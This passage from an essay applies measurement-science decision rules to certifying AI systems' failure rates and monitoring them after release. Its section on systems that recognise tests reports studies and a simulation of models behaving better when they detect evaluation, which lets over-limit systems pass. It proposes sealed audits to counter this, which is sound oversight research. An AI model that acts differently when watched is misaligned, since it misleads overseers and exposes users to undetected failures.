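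The two approaches also combine well. Suppose twelve named conditions make up 80% of expected traffic, and the developer tests all twelve and they meet the limit. It then draws 14 more from the rest, in proportion to expected traffic, and these pass too. By Wilks's rule, it can be 95% confident that at least 80% of the remaining traffic meets the limit. That brings the total to at least 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 96% of traffic, after testing 26 conditions instead of 59.

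## Decision rules: from a measured value to a verdict

The test of Hindi chat in Lucknow gave a corrected failure rate of 3.4%, with a standard uncertainty of 1.07 percentage points, against a limit of 5%. The measured rate is below the limit, but the interval of ±2.1 points around it extends above the limit. A developer could reasonably call this a pass or decline to, so the specification has to state in advance which reading counts. JCGM's 2012 guide to conformity assessment describes the main rules to choose from.

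### Conformance probability

The permitted range here contains every true failure rate from 0% to 5%. A measurement can't reveal the true rate, but the measured value and its uncertainty give a probability distribution for it. The conformance probability is the share of that distribution inside the permitted range. For a normal distribution and an upper limit, it is

p_c = Φ((T − y)/u),

where T is the limit, y the measured value and u its standard uncertainty. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre.

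JCGM gives the example of a Zener diode (an electronic component) whose breakdown voltage must be no higher than −5.40 V. A laboratory measures −5.47 V with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 V. The result is 1.4 standard uncertainties inside the limit, and Φ(1.4) is 0.92, so the diode has a 92% chance of meeting the requirement. For Hindi chat, the limit is 5, the measured value is 3.4 and the standard uncertainty is 1.07. The result is 1.5 standard uncertainties inside the limit, which gives a 93% chance of meeting the requirement.

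The calculation assumes that the developer knew almost nothing about the failure rate before the test. If ten earlier versions all had rates near 1%, the probability should be higher, and JCGM's method can take this into account. But a new model may behave quite differently from earlier versions, so a developer that wants to use their results as evidence in the new model's favour should include this in the rule before testing.

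### Simple acceptance and guard bands

Under simple acceptance, a system passes if the measured value is within the limit. Hindi chat would pass, and so would a system measured at exactly 5%, even though half of its distribution lies above the limit, making the risk of false acceptance 50%. Laboratories usually combine this rule with a cap on the uncertainty. In legal metrology, for example, an inspector may accept an instrument this way only if the expanded uncertainty is at most a third of the permitted error. A third of 5% is about 1.7 points, so the Hindi test, with an expanded uncertainty of 2.1 points, would be too imprecise.

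Guarded acceptance moves the pass mark instead. The measured value must be no higher than T − w, where w is the guard band. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for the world's accredited laboratories, include a list of common guard bands as multiples of the expanded uncertainty U. Applied to Hindi chat, with U at 2.14 points, some of them work out as follows:

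| Guard band | Highest measured rate that passes | Largest risk of false acceptance | Hindi chat at 3.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 50% | Pass |
| 0.83 U | 3.2% | 5% | Fail |
| U | 2.9% | 2.5% | Fail |
| 1.5 U | 1.8% | 0.16% | Fail |

The risk in the third column applies to a system measured exactly at the pass mark and is smaller for a system with a better result. ILAC also lists a guard band of 3U, for a risk below one in a million. In this example, that guard band would put the pass mark below zero, so no result could pass until the developer made the test more precise.

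Guarded rejection sets the pass mark outside the limit, so that a failing result is strong evidence of a violation. The police need this for speeding tickets. If a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, an officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at about 107 km/h or above. A regulator that fines companies for exceeding a failure rate might choose a similar rule. A measured failure rate of 3.4% could then be too high for the developer to prove that it met the limit, and even further from what the regulator would need to prove a violation.

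### Results that are neither a pass nor a fail

A rule can have more than two outcomes. UKAS describes a rule for the diodes that accepts those with a conformance probability of 95% or more, rejects those at 90% or less, and sets the others aside as undetermined. The diode at 92% is undetermined, and Hindi chat at 93% would be too.

ILAC has a version with four outcomes. With a guard band of U on either side of the limit, Hindi chat would pass up to 2.9%, get a "conditional pass" up to 5%, a "conditional fail" up to 7.1%, and fail above that. This gives an engineer more information than a pass or fail alone. It is less suitable for advertising, because a conditional pass can have an almost 50% risk of being wrong, and buyers will probably notice only the word "pass".

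An undetermined result is useful only if the specification states what happens next. If the developer may release the system anyway, the rule amounts to simple acceptance. A safer default is to hold the release and test more. According to the uncertainty budget, ten times as many requests would reduce the standard uncertainty to 0.85 points. If the measured rate stayed at 3.4%, the system would then pass under the rule that allows a 5% risk of false acceptance (3.4 + 1.645 × 0.85 = 4.8%) but still fail under the stricter guard band of U (3.4 + 2 × 0.85 = 5.1%).

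### Who pays for a wrong verdict

Metrologists call the risk of false acceptance the consumer's risk, because the customer usually suffers when a bad product passes inspection. The risk of false rejection is the producer's risk, because the producer can't sell a good product that fails inspection.

JCGM works through both errors for a factory that makes precision resistors, 10% of which are outside the permitted range. The factory measures every resistor and applies a guard band of a quarter of U. Out of 100 resistors, 84 pass, and one of these is bad. Of the 16 that fail, 7 are good. A wider guard band would catch more bad resistors but throw away more good ones, so with a given instrument the factory can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

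A better instrument can reduce both kinds of mistake. In another of JCGM's calculations, the factory uses simple acceptance and cuts its measurement uncertainty to a fifth of what it was. The share of products that are bad but pass falls from 0.1% to 0.04%, and the share that are good but fail falls from 1.5% to 0.07%. Whether this is worth the money depends on the price of the instrument and the cost of mistakes. An AI developer can reduce uncertainty by running more test prompts, which are cheap, so it will often be worthwhile.

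These factory-wide risks are averages, and they can be low because most products are far from the limit. ILAC warns that an instrument can pass under a rule with an average risk of 2% even when that instrument's own risk is nearly 50%. An AI developer releases only a few models a year, so the risk for the particular system matters more than the average.

ILAC considers the risk to be the customer's, since the customer chooses the decision rule and bears the consequences. AI developers mostly choose their own rules, and a false acceptance may harm someone who has never heard of the product, such as a fraud victim. A regulator or large buyer therefore has good reason to set the maximum risk of false acceptance and let the developer decide how much testing to pay for.

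### A rule agreed before the test

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that issues a verdict to define its decision rule clearly. The laboratory must agree on the rule with the customer unless the specification already contains one. It must also document the rule, taking into account the level of risk the rule carries, and identify in the report which results the verdict covers and which requirements they meet. ILAC adds that the laboratory and customer should agree on the rule before the measurements, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with another.

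On 1 January 2026 a new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over ILAC's role, including issuing this guidance. UKAS (2026) reported in June that Global ACI had reissued the guidelines under the same title and that they are technically equivalent to the old ones.

Customers sometimes ask a laboratory to "ignore uncertainty", which the standard doesn't permit. If such a customer needs a thread to hold a load of 10 N, UKAS suggests that the laboratory apply 10.1 N, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.1 N, and report a simple pass if the thread holds. This builds the guard band into the test, and the risk of false acceptance is 2.3%. An AI developer could likewise test conversations somewhat longer than the declared maximum, provided that failures become more common with length.

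A published verdict should include the decision rule used to reach it. Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues (2021), in *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation*, point out that nobody can calculate the risk if a certificate gives only the permitted range and the word "conforming". If the rule uses a guard band, a reader can recover the uncertainty from the permitted limit, the pass mark and the minimum conformance probability. For example, if a developer reports a limit of 5%, a pass mark of 3.24% and a minimum probability of 95%, a customer can calculate the uncertainty as u = (5 − 3.24)/1.645 = 1.07 percentage points.

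### Counting failures

The normal distribution fits poorly when a test finds only a few failures. The developer can then base the rule on the number of failures, using the exact binomial distribution. After k failures in n independent cases, the upper bound on the true failure rate is

U(k, n) = Beta⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, n − k),

where α is the accepted risk and Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of the beta distribution, a standard spreadsheet function. (This U is a bound on the rate, not an expanded uncertainty.) The system passes if the bound is no higher than the limit.

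deVadoss uses a limit of 5%, a risk of 2.5% and 400 cases, which allows at most 11 failures. A system whose true rate is exactly 5% would have 20 failures on average. It would have 11 or fewer 1.9% of the time and 12 or fewer 3.6% of the time, so 12 is one too many. Since 11 failures are 2.75% of 400, the rule contains a guard band of 2.25 points without anyone having to choose one.

Such a small test often fails systems that are well within the limit. One with a true failure rate of 3.3% passes only 33% of the time. With 1,600 cases, the rule allows 62 failures, or 3.9%, and the same system passes 91% of the time. The risk of accepting a system at the limit is still no more than 2.5%.

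The 2.5% is the largest chance that a system at or above the limit will pass. The chance that a system that has passed is bad can be higher. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems to the 400-case test, of which 900 have a true rate just over 5% and 100 have a rate of 2%. About 17 of the bad systems and 89 of the good ones will pass, so 16% of the systems that pass will be bad.

For rare failures, the simplest rule is to allow none. If a system passes n test cases without a failure, the upper bound on its true failure rate is 1 − α^(1/n), or roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. To show that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs 29,956 cases without a failure. Allowing one failure raises this to about 47,400 cases. The system must be far better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it completes 30,000 cases without a failure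 only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it does so 74% of the time.

The formula covers only sampling error, and deVadoss's simulations leave out errors by the judge, which matter a great deal in a test this strict. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000 would report about 30 failures for a perfect system, so people would have to check every flagged reply. If the judge also misses 10% of real failures, the developer needs about 33,300 clean cases.

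### When the limit is a permitted degradation

If the specification limits degradation, the developer has to compare two measured rates. A finding of "no significant difference" would not show that the system had stayed within a margin, and neither does OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra was "on par" with its predecessor. Suppose an assistant fails in 10 of 200 English cases and 16 of 200 unrelated Hindi ones. The degradation is 3 percentage points with a standard error of 2.5, so it isn't significant. But the one-sided 95% upper bound is 7 points, so the assistant should not pass if the margin is 2 points. A rule based on significance would also reward the developer for running small tests, which are less likely to detect degradation.

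In a non-inferiority test, as used in drug trials, the developer must show that the degradation is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand. The system passes if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the degradation is below the margin, which limits the risk of wrongly passing it to 5%. This rule is equivalent to guarded acceptance with a guard band of 1.645 standard errors.

An equivalence test also rules out a large change in the other direction. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m, where m is the margin. For harmful replies, a non-inferiority test is enough because a decrease is acceptable. An equivalence test is useful when a change in either direction would be a warning. For example, a fall in refusals could mean weaker safeguards, while a rise could mean a less useful product.

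*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that developers shrink to run more cheaply and then describe as "near-lossless". Its preregistered plan includes the commitment that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

A difference can also be statistically significant and still small enough to accept, as the average degradation under ReAct was in Gringras's experiment (p = 0.017). When Gringras tested each benchmark separately, ReAct met the 2-point margin on three of the four, the critic on one and map-reduce on none. A developer that tested only the averages would have passed the critic despite its 7.6-point loss on the bias questions.

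The formula for the interval has to work for rates near 0% or 100%. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tests a time-saving technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. With a margin of 3 points, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two measured ability rather than safety and found a difference of exactly zero. They failed only because the usual formula does not work when scores reach their maximum.

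Choosing the margin after seeing the data is a more serious mistake, because any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each result would have met, but treats it only as a bound on how large the effect could be. One comparison with 33 items found a difference of −0.08 standard deviations. It would have passed only with a margin of at least ±0.43, so the paper classes it as inconclusive rather than as evidence of no effect.

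Tighter margins require many more test cases. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% in both conditions, and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing with a 5% risk of a wrong pass. A margin of 2 percentage points then requires about 1,470 unrelated cases in each condition, while a margin of 0.2 points requires about 147,000. Using the same requests in both conditions reduces these numbers, often considerably.

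### Repeated certification

A developer that can keep retesting a bad system will eventually get it accepted. Under the 400-case rule, a system at the limit has a 1.9% chance of passing each test. If the developer runs ten fresh tests and reports only the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 17%. Honest developers have a similar problem, because every new version needs a new test, which adds another chance of a false acceptance.

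deVadoss simulated 24 certifications in a row, with 400 cases in each. In each round there was a 70% chance that the version was acceptable, with a true failure rate of 2%. Otherwise its rate was exactly at the limit of 5%, which counts as unacceptable. The simulation compared three ways of managing a 5% error allowance:

- **Halving:** the allowed risk is 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and so on. The total can never exceed 5%.
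- **Resetting:** every round has the full 5%.
- **Alpha-investing:** the developer has a budget of risk and spends some of it on each test. A failed certification uses up that part, and a successful one earns some back.

| Method | Chance of at least one false certification | False certifications as a share of all | Acceptable versions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1.0% | 0.3% | 21% |
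| Resetting | 23.1% | 1.6% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 2.7% | 92% |

Halving protects against even one false certification, but it soon makes certification nearly impossible. By the tenth round, a version may have at most 4 failures in 400 cases, and a good version passes only about 10% of the time. Alpha-investing allows some false certifications but keeps their expected share of all certifications below roughly 5%. deVadoss thinks a regulator may care most about this share.

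In this simulation, though, resetting did slightly better than alpha-investing in every column. But alpha-investing's guarantee doesn't depend on most versions being good. If all 24 versions had been exactly at the limit, resetting would have had a 58% chance of certifying at least one, and every certification would have been false. Alpha-investing's budget would have shrunk after each failure. When the unacceptable versions had a rate of 8% instead of 5%, none of the three methods certified them often enough to matter.

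For failures that could kill people, one false certification may be too many, which favours halving. The developer can make halving workable by using larger tests. With 1,600 cases, a version could pass the tenth round with up to 47 failures, and a version with a true failure rate of 2% would pass more than 99% of the time. For milder failures, alpha-investing is probably the better compromise.

A company could get around any of these methods by splitting one product into several and claiming a new allowance for each. deVadoss proposes setting one allowance for the whole company, which the company then divides among its products. The regulator would then have to know which products belong to which company.

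### Certificates that escalate

Software could apply a three-way rule. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) proposes a signed, machine-readable certificate modelled on those for calibrated instruments. The certificate identifies the model and the test data, and gives the score, its 95% interval, the method and a deadline for repeating the measurement. The score combines measures of accuracy, explainability and robustness on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

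A worked example uses a simulated pair of checks on an AI agent, one before it acts and one after. The combined score is 0.808, with an interval from 0.768 to 0.847. If a customer requires at least 0.75, the whole interval is above the threshold and the software allows the action. If the customer requires 0.80, the threshold falls inside the interval, so the software escalates the decision instead of allowing or refusing the action.

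Both checks used the same test cases, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Treating the errors as independent would have narrowed the interval to between 0.773 and 0.843. With a threshold of 0.77, the narrower interval would lead to a pass, while the correct one would lead to an escalation. In another example, two credit models were tested on the same 300 loan applicants, and wrongly assuming independence made the interval 24% too narrow.

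Escalation is a sensible response to a borderline result, but it needs someone with the time and authority to decide. If thousands of actions a day fall into the undecided zone, reviewers will probably start approving them without much thought. A combined score is a poor basis for a safety limit because good accuracy can offset poor robustness. The same certificate could instead list a failure rate for each declared condition, and the software could escalate if the interval around any rate crossed its limit.

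### Verdicts that rest on judgement

JCGM wrote its rules for quantities such as voltages. They also apply to a failure rate, which is a number with an uncertainty, but not directly to the individual verdicts used to calculate it. UKAS discusses a similar case, in which an inspector classifies the fading of an artificially aged textile as none, mild, moderate, strong or total. Calculating the uncertainty of "moderate" makes no sense. Instead, the laboratory sets limits for everything it can measure, such as the soaking time and the drying temperature, and requires the inspector to classify reference samples correctly.

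For an AI test, the conditions to control include the model version, the reasoning effort, the maximum reply length, and the judge's version and instructions. The reference samples would be replies that people have already graded carefully, mixed in with the new ones so that the developer notices if the judge's standard drifts.

In one of UKAS's examples, the inspector must be at least 99.5% reliable in a daily test. A judge model would need to give 598 correct verdicts in a row to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. Even a judge this reliable may not be good enough for a strict limit. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe replies, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about five to one.

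Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no. UKAS considers a scale for how well a dye resists fading, in steps of 0.5, on which results from 1.5 to 2.5 are acceptable. If the true level is equally likely to be the one the inspector reports or either of its neighbours, it is certain to be acceptable when the result is 2.0, but has only a two-thirds chance when the result is 1.5 or 2.5. Verdicts on AI replies are similarly least reliable near the score that separates safe from harmful.

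Counting every borderline reply as a failure in effect puts a guard band on each verdict. A developer that also adds a guard band to the overall rate allows for the same doubt twice and will fail many good systems. It is usually better to have people grade the borderline replies, correct the rate for the judge's remaining errors, and then apply a single guard band.

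## Checking the limit after release

The assistant in Lucknow may meet its 5% limit in Hindi chat on the day of the test and exceed it three months later. Its customers or the model may have changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that providers update models under unchanged names. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A customer who knew only the model's name would have had no reason to repeat the test.

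Changing a single setting after release can make a model's safety behaviour worse. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator who turned reasoning off to save money would therefore expose a problem that a test with reasoning on had missed. Kaplan caused the damage deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

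Under deVadoss's format, a claim ends as soon as the configuration no longer matches its digest. But a customer who uses the model through an API can't compute a digest of the model itself, and a digest doesn't reflect changes in the customers.

### Systems that recognise a test

A verdict can also be wrong from the start if the system behaves better when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

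Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions significantly more often than earlier models did that it is being tested. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 adds that models do not always say so when they recognise a test, so counting the mentions underestimates how often they recognise one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned the testing too often for the results to be reliable.

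Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" of more than 1%, and another that found that saying "this is a test" had limited effect on a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation, rather than better, because it has worked out that its actions have no consequences.

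When systems behave better in tests than in use, the tests can greatly understate how often they fail. deVadoss simulated systems that fail 60% less often in the test cases they recognise. The limit was a 5% failure rate, and a system passed if it failed at most 11 of 400 cases. The table shows how often systems over the limit would pass.

| True failure rate | Recognises no test cases | Recognises half | Recognises all |
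|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74% |
| 8% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 37% |
| 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 12% |

A system with a true failure rate of 6% that recognises every test case fails in only 2.4% of them, so it usually passes. It would pass a larger test even more often, because with 1,600 cases the rule allows 62 failures and this system would have about 38. The 60% reduction is deVadoss's assumption for the simulation, and the reduction in any real system could be much smaller or zero.

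### Auditing a secret sample of real traffic

The remedy that deVadoss proposes is a sealed audit, which uses real requests as its test cases:

1. Before a period of use begins, an auditor draws a random list of, say, 400 of the next 100,000 requests.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment. This is a code computed from the list, which keeps the list secret but would reveal any later change to it.
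3. The system handles all 100,000 requests as usual.
4. Someone independent judges what the system did in the 400 selected cases.
5. The auditor publishes the list, and anyone can check it against the code.

Nothing in the system's input depends on whether a request is on the list, so the system can't behave better on listed requests. A system with a true failure rate of 6% therefore passes only 0.2% of the time, however good it is at recognising tests.

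The same sample can be used to grade the evaluator who approved the system. Suppose the evaluator predicted a failure rate of r and the true rate is p. If the evaluator's penalty for each case is the squared difference between r and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²,

which is lowest when r equals p. An evaluator who relied on a test that the system recognised would get a worse score.

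This check depends on who judges the outcomes. deVadoss concedes that a company that controls the judging can corrupt the audit, and that no statistical method prevents this. The system must also be unable to see the judging while it works. Some failures are easier for an outsider to judge than others. For example, an outsider can easily check whether the assistant e-mailed the wholesaler's price list to a customer, but would find it much harder to establish whether the assistant left a known obstacle out of a report.

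A random sample may also contain few relevant cases. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the auditor needs to sample about 400,000 requests to get 400 harmful ones. A filter could pick out likely candidates, but the audit would then not cover harmful requests that the filter missed. Because a sealed audit can start only when real people are using the system, a developer would be wise to begin with a small release.

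### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A sealed audit gives one verdict at the end of each period. A developer that wants to notice trouble sooner will check the results as they come in, but ordinary confidence bounds aren't designed for repeated checks. A 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong each time. If a system is exactly at its limit and the developer tests it on fresh data every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

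Adding each week's data to the old data, instead of starting afresh, slows the growth of this error but doesn't stop it. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a developer who recalculates an ordinary 90% bound as the sample grows to 1,000 cases. The share of runs with a false alarm quickly rose above the intended 10%.

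The developer could divide the permitted error among the checks using the halving rule for repeated certification. This controls false alarms but delays real alarms. In the simulation, the bound did not tighten as more data came in.

A better solution is a bound that stays valid however often the developer looks. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who bets that the failure rate is above the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the gambler starts with 1 rupee. Every failure multiplies the money by 4, and every safe case multiplies it by 0.842. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

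0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1,

so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 rupee into 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the game never ends. A developer that raises the alarm at 20 rupees therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising it falsely. To get a lower bound on the failure rate, the developer runs the game against every possible limit and takes the lowest one that the gambler hasn't yet beaten.

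These multipliers suit a jump to 20%, which they would typically detect after a little over 20 cases. If the rate rose only to 8%, the gambler would usually lose money and might never raise the alarm. Practical methods therefore adjust the bets as they go or combine several kinds of bet.

### A monitor that can run continuously

Podkopaev and Ramdas use such bounds in a monitor with three steps:

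1. The developer tests the system in the reference condition and calculates an upper bound U on its true failure rate there.
2. After each new judged case, or each batch, it calculates a continuously valid lower bound L on the average failure rate since release.
3. It raises an alarm if L is greater than U + m, where m is the degradation it is willing to tolerate.

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the bounds is wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%.

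Suppose the assistant failed in 10 of 1,000 reference cases, and the developer tolerates a rise of 2 percentage points. The upper bound on the reference rate is 1.8%, so the alarm goes off when the lower bound on the current rate passes 3.8%. If the true rate rises from 1% to 3.5%, the system has exceeded the margin, but the alarm will probably not go off. With 100 failures in 10,000 reference cases, the upper bound would be 1.2% and the alarm level 3.2%. The developer has to run the reference test only once, and a larger test makes the monitor more sensitive for as long as the monitor runs.

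The monitor does not raise an alarm over harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits, set a tolerance of 10 percentage points, and then tested it on altered images. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently push the error rate over the tolerance. Shifting the digits sideways did, although it looks to a person like the mildest change. A monitor that only detected unusual images would have raised alarms over the harmless changes too.

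Betting bounds of this kind assume that the failure rate is constant after the change. When the rate keeps drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, which is valid for the average failure rate so far. But that average can be slow to reflect a recent jump. If the assistant fails in 2% of its first 10,000 cases and 20% after that, the average reaches 5% only after another 2,000 cases, about 400 of them failures.

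The developer can avoid this by starting a new monitor with every case and responding to the first alarm from any of them. The guarantee is then weaker. If each monitor has a probability δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average wait for a false alarm from the whole set is at least 1/δ cases. To guarantee an average wait of at least 10,000 cases, the developer has to set δ at 0.01%, which makes each monitor slower to react.

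### Combining human verdicts with a model's predictions

A monitor needs verdicts on real cases, and people are slow and expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a model judge most cases and use a few human verdicts to correct it. In its simplest form, the estimated failure rate is

average model verdict on the unlabelled cases + average of (human verdict − model verdict) on the labelled cases.

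Suppose the model flags 6% of the unlabelled cases. On the cases that people have also judged, it flags 5% and they flag 4%, so the correction is one percentage point and the estimate is 6% − 1% = 5%. A poor model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because the correction removes the model's average error. The full method therefore gives the model's verdicts more weight the better they have matched the human ones so far.

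In a test with a language model that answered exam-style questions, each step had one case with a known correct answer and 15 without. The questions became harder from step 200, and the true average error rate crossed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the labelled cases raised it at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the predicting model and the adjustable weight, the alarm came at step 450 on average. When there was no harmful change, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target throughout.

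The gain is useful but modest. Even the best version needed about 170 labelled cases to raise the alarm after the system exceeded the limit. Zhang and colleagues allowed a fairly high total false-alarm probability of 25% in most of their experiments, and a stricter setting would delay the alarm further. In a separate experiment with images, a monitor without labels never raised the alarm during the test.

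### Testing a margin without labels

The suitability filter of Pouget and colleagues is designed for situations where nobody can label the new data. The developer takes labelled data from the original condition and, for each example, computes 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its two most likely answers. The developer then trains a simple statistical model to predict from these signals whether the classifier is right.

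The developer applies this model to a test set and to the customer's unlabelled data to estimate the accuracy on each. A non-inferiority test then compares the difference between the two estimates with the margin, and the result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive".

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on a collection of satellite images, in which the classifier had to identify land use. They set the margin at zero, so the filter should not have given a verdict of "suitable" if accuracy dropped at all. In the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy fell by more than 3 percentage points, the filter never gave that verdict. It sometimes gave it wrongly when the drop was smaller.

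The guarantee depends on the estimated accuracy being right, on average, for the new data as well as the old. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 90% on the test set and 80% on the customer's data, but the filter estimates 90% and 88%. The estimated drop would be only 2 points, so with a margin of 5 points, the filter would mark the classifier as suitable.

If the developer knew about the 8-point error, it could subtract it from the margin:

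m′ = 5 + 0 − 8 = −3,

where the 0 is the estimation error on the test set. The customer's estimated accuracy would then have to be at least 3 points *higher* than the test set's, and the classifier would correctly miss out. But to measure the error, someone has to label a sample of the customer's data. Pouget and colleagues recommend doing this periodically, and they show that without some knowledge of the error no guarantee is possible. Their own experiments used the margin without a correction.

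I would be cautious about using this method for safety behaviour. A classifier is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, but an assistant may give harmful help with complete confidence. Pouget and colleagues also designed the filter for changes in the inputs and for honest participants, so it would not detect a new refusal policy, and an attacker might easily fool it. It could still be useful as a quick first check to help the developer decide where to send its human judges.

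### How many failures before the alarm

Large jumps in the failure rate are easy to detect, but small rises can go unnoticed for a long time. deVadoss simulated 2,000 runs of 2,000 cases each, in which the failure rate rose from 2% halfway through. When it jumped to 20%, the monitor raised the alarm in every run, after an average of 55 cases, about 11 of which would be failures. When it rose to 8%, the monitor raised the alarm in only 45% of runs, after an average of 490 cases. In the other 55%, the system stayed well over its 5% limit for 1,000 cases without an alarm.

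The delay is measured in judged cases only. If the wholesaler has one request in 100 judged, 55 judged cases mean 5,500 requests. At a failure rate of 20%, about 1,100 of those requests go wrong before the alarm. Waiting for the verdicts makes the delay longer, and deVadoss's simulation doesn't include that wait.

A developer can test its alarm in advance. Kaplan made models worse by known amounts to find the smallest change the measurement could detect. The developer could do the same by running its monitor on stored replies from a weakened version of the assistant.

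### After the alarm

An alarm shows that the failure rate has probably risen too far, but not why. The cause may be new customers, an updated model or a changed judge. Comparing the results for each context will often narrow down the cause. The developer can also have the judge regrade some old replies to see whether its standard has changed.

Meanwhile the fallback takes over, which for the wholesaler means employees answer the customers. Suppose a failure costs 1,000 rupees, employees fail in 1% of cases, and having an employee handle a request costs 100 rupees more than using the assistant. If the assistant's failure rate has jumped to 20%, switching to employees prevents an average of 0.19 failures per request. This saves 190 rupees, more than the 100 rupees the switch costs. If the rate has risen only to 8%, the switch saves 70 rupees per request, which is less than it costs.

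deVadoss gives the general rule that withdrawing the system reduces the total loss only if

f < p₁ − p_f,

where f is the extra cost of the fallback per case, measured in failures, p₁ is the system's new failure rate and p_f is the fallback's. Anyone who looks only at the number of incidents will always favour withdrawal when the fallback fails less often, because the count leaves out what the fallback costs. deVadoss therefore wants companies to report how often they use the fallback as well as how often the system fails.

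A company shouldn't ignore an alarm just because it calculates that withdrawal isn't worthwhile. The company pays for the employees, while other people may suffer the failures, so it has a reason to underestimate the harm. If withdrawal isn't worthwhile at 8%, the 5% limit may have been too strict, or the developer may need a cheaper fallback, which could be returning to the previous version, removing the assistant's access to e-mail, or having a person approve only the riskiest actions. The developer should settle the limit and the fallback in the specification before release, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep the system running.

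### Expiry dates

The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the system is within the limit, because the monitor raises an alarm only on strong evidence that the system is over it. Passing a new test requires strong evidence that the system is within the limit. A system that fails in 8% of cases could have a better-than-even chance of getting through 1,000 judged cases without an alarm, but it has practically no chance of passing a new 400-case test unless it recognises the test. An expiry date forces the developer to run a new test.

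deVadoss sets the expiry as a number of cases. A calendar date is a sensible addition, since a product with few users could otherwise keep its certificate for years while its customers and the rules changed. The right interval depends on how quickly conditions change and how much harm an undetected rise could do. If the failure rate rose from 5% to 8% without an alarm, 100,000 more cases would include 3,000 extra failures.

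Other industries have approvals that lapse. In the United States, an aircraft's standard airworthiness certificate stays in effect only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules. The FDA can approve a drug early on condition that the company runs further studies, and can withdraw the approval if those studies fail. The EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but deVadoss points out that it sets no expiry date or level of confidence.

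An expiry date could also matter in court. In US law, breaking a safety regulation can count as negligence in itself. No regulation yet requires companies to file these claims, but deVadoss argues that if one did, a company that kept its system running after the expiry date or an alarm would have broken a duty it had put in writing. A court would then not need to debate whether the company had acted reasonably.

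### Difficulties in practice

In 2025 NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines what the participants said with a review of 87 papers. The paper collects opinions and doesn't measure how common each problem is, but many of the complaints concern things a specification could settle. Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline, called for thresholds that would trigger a review, and said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. How often to monitor is also an open question.

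Writing these things down doesn't supply the missing verdicts. Correct answers for real cases are often late, expensive or unavailable, and several participants mentioned the high cost of thorough monitoring. Privacy is another obstacle, because an independent judge may have to read customers' conversations. The wholesaler would need its customers' permission, or a way to remove names and account details without removing the evidence of a failure.

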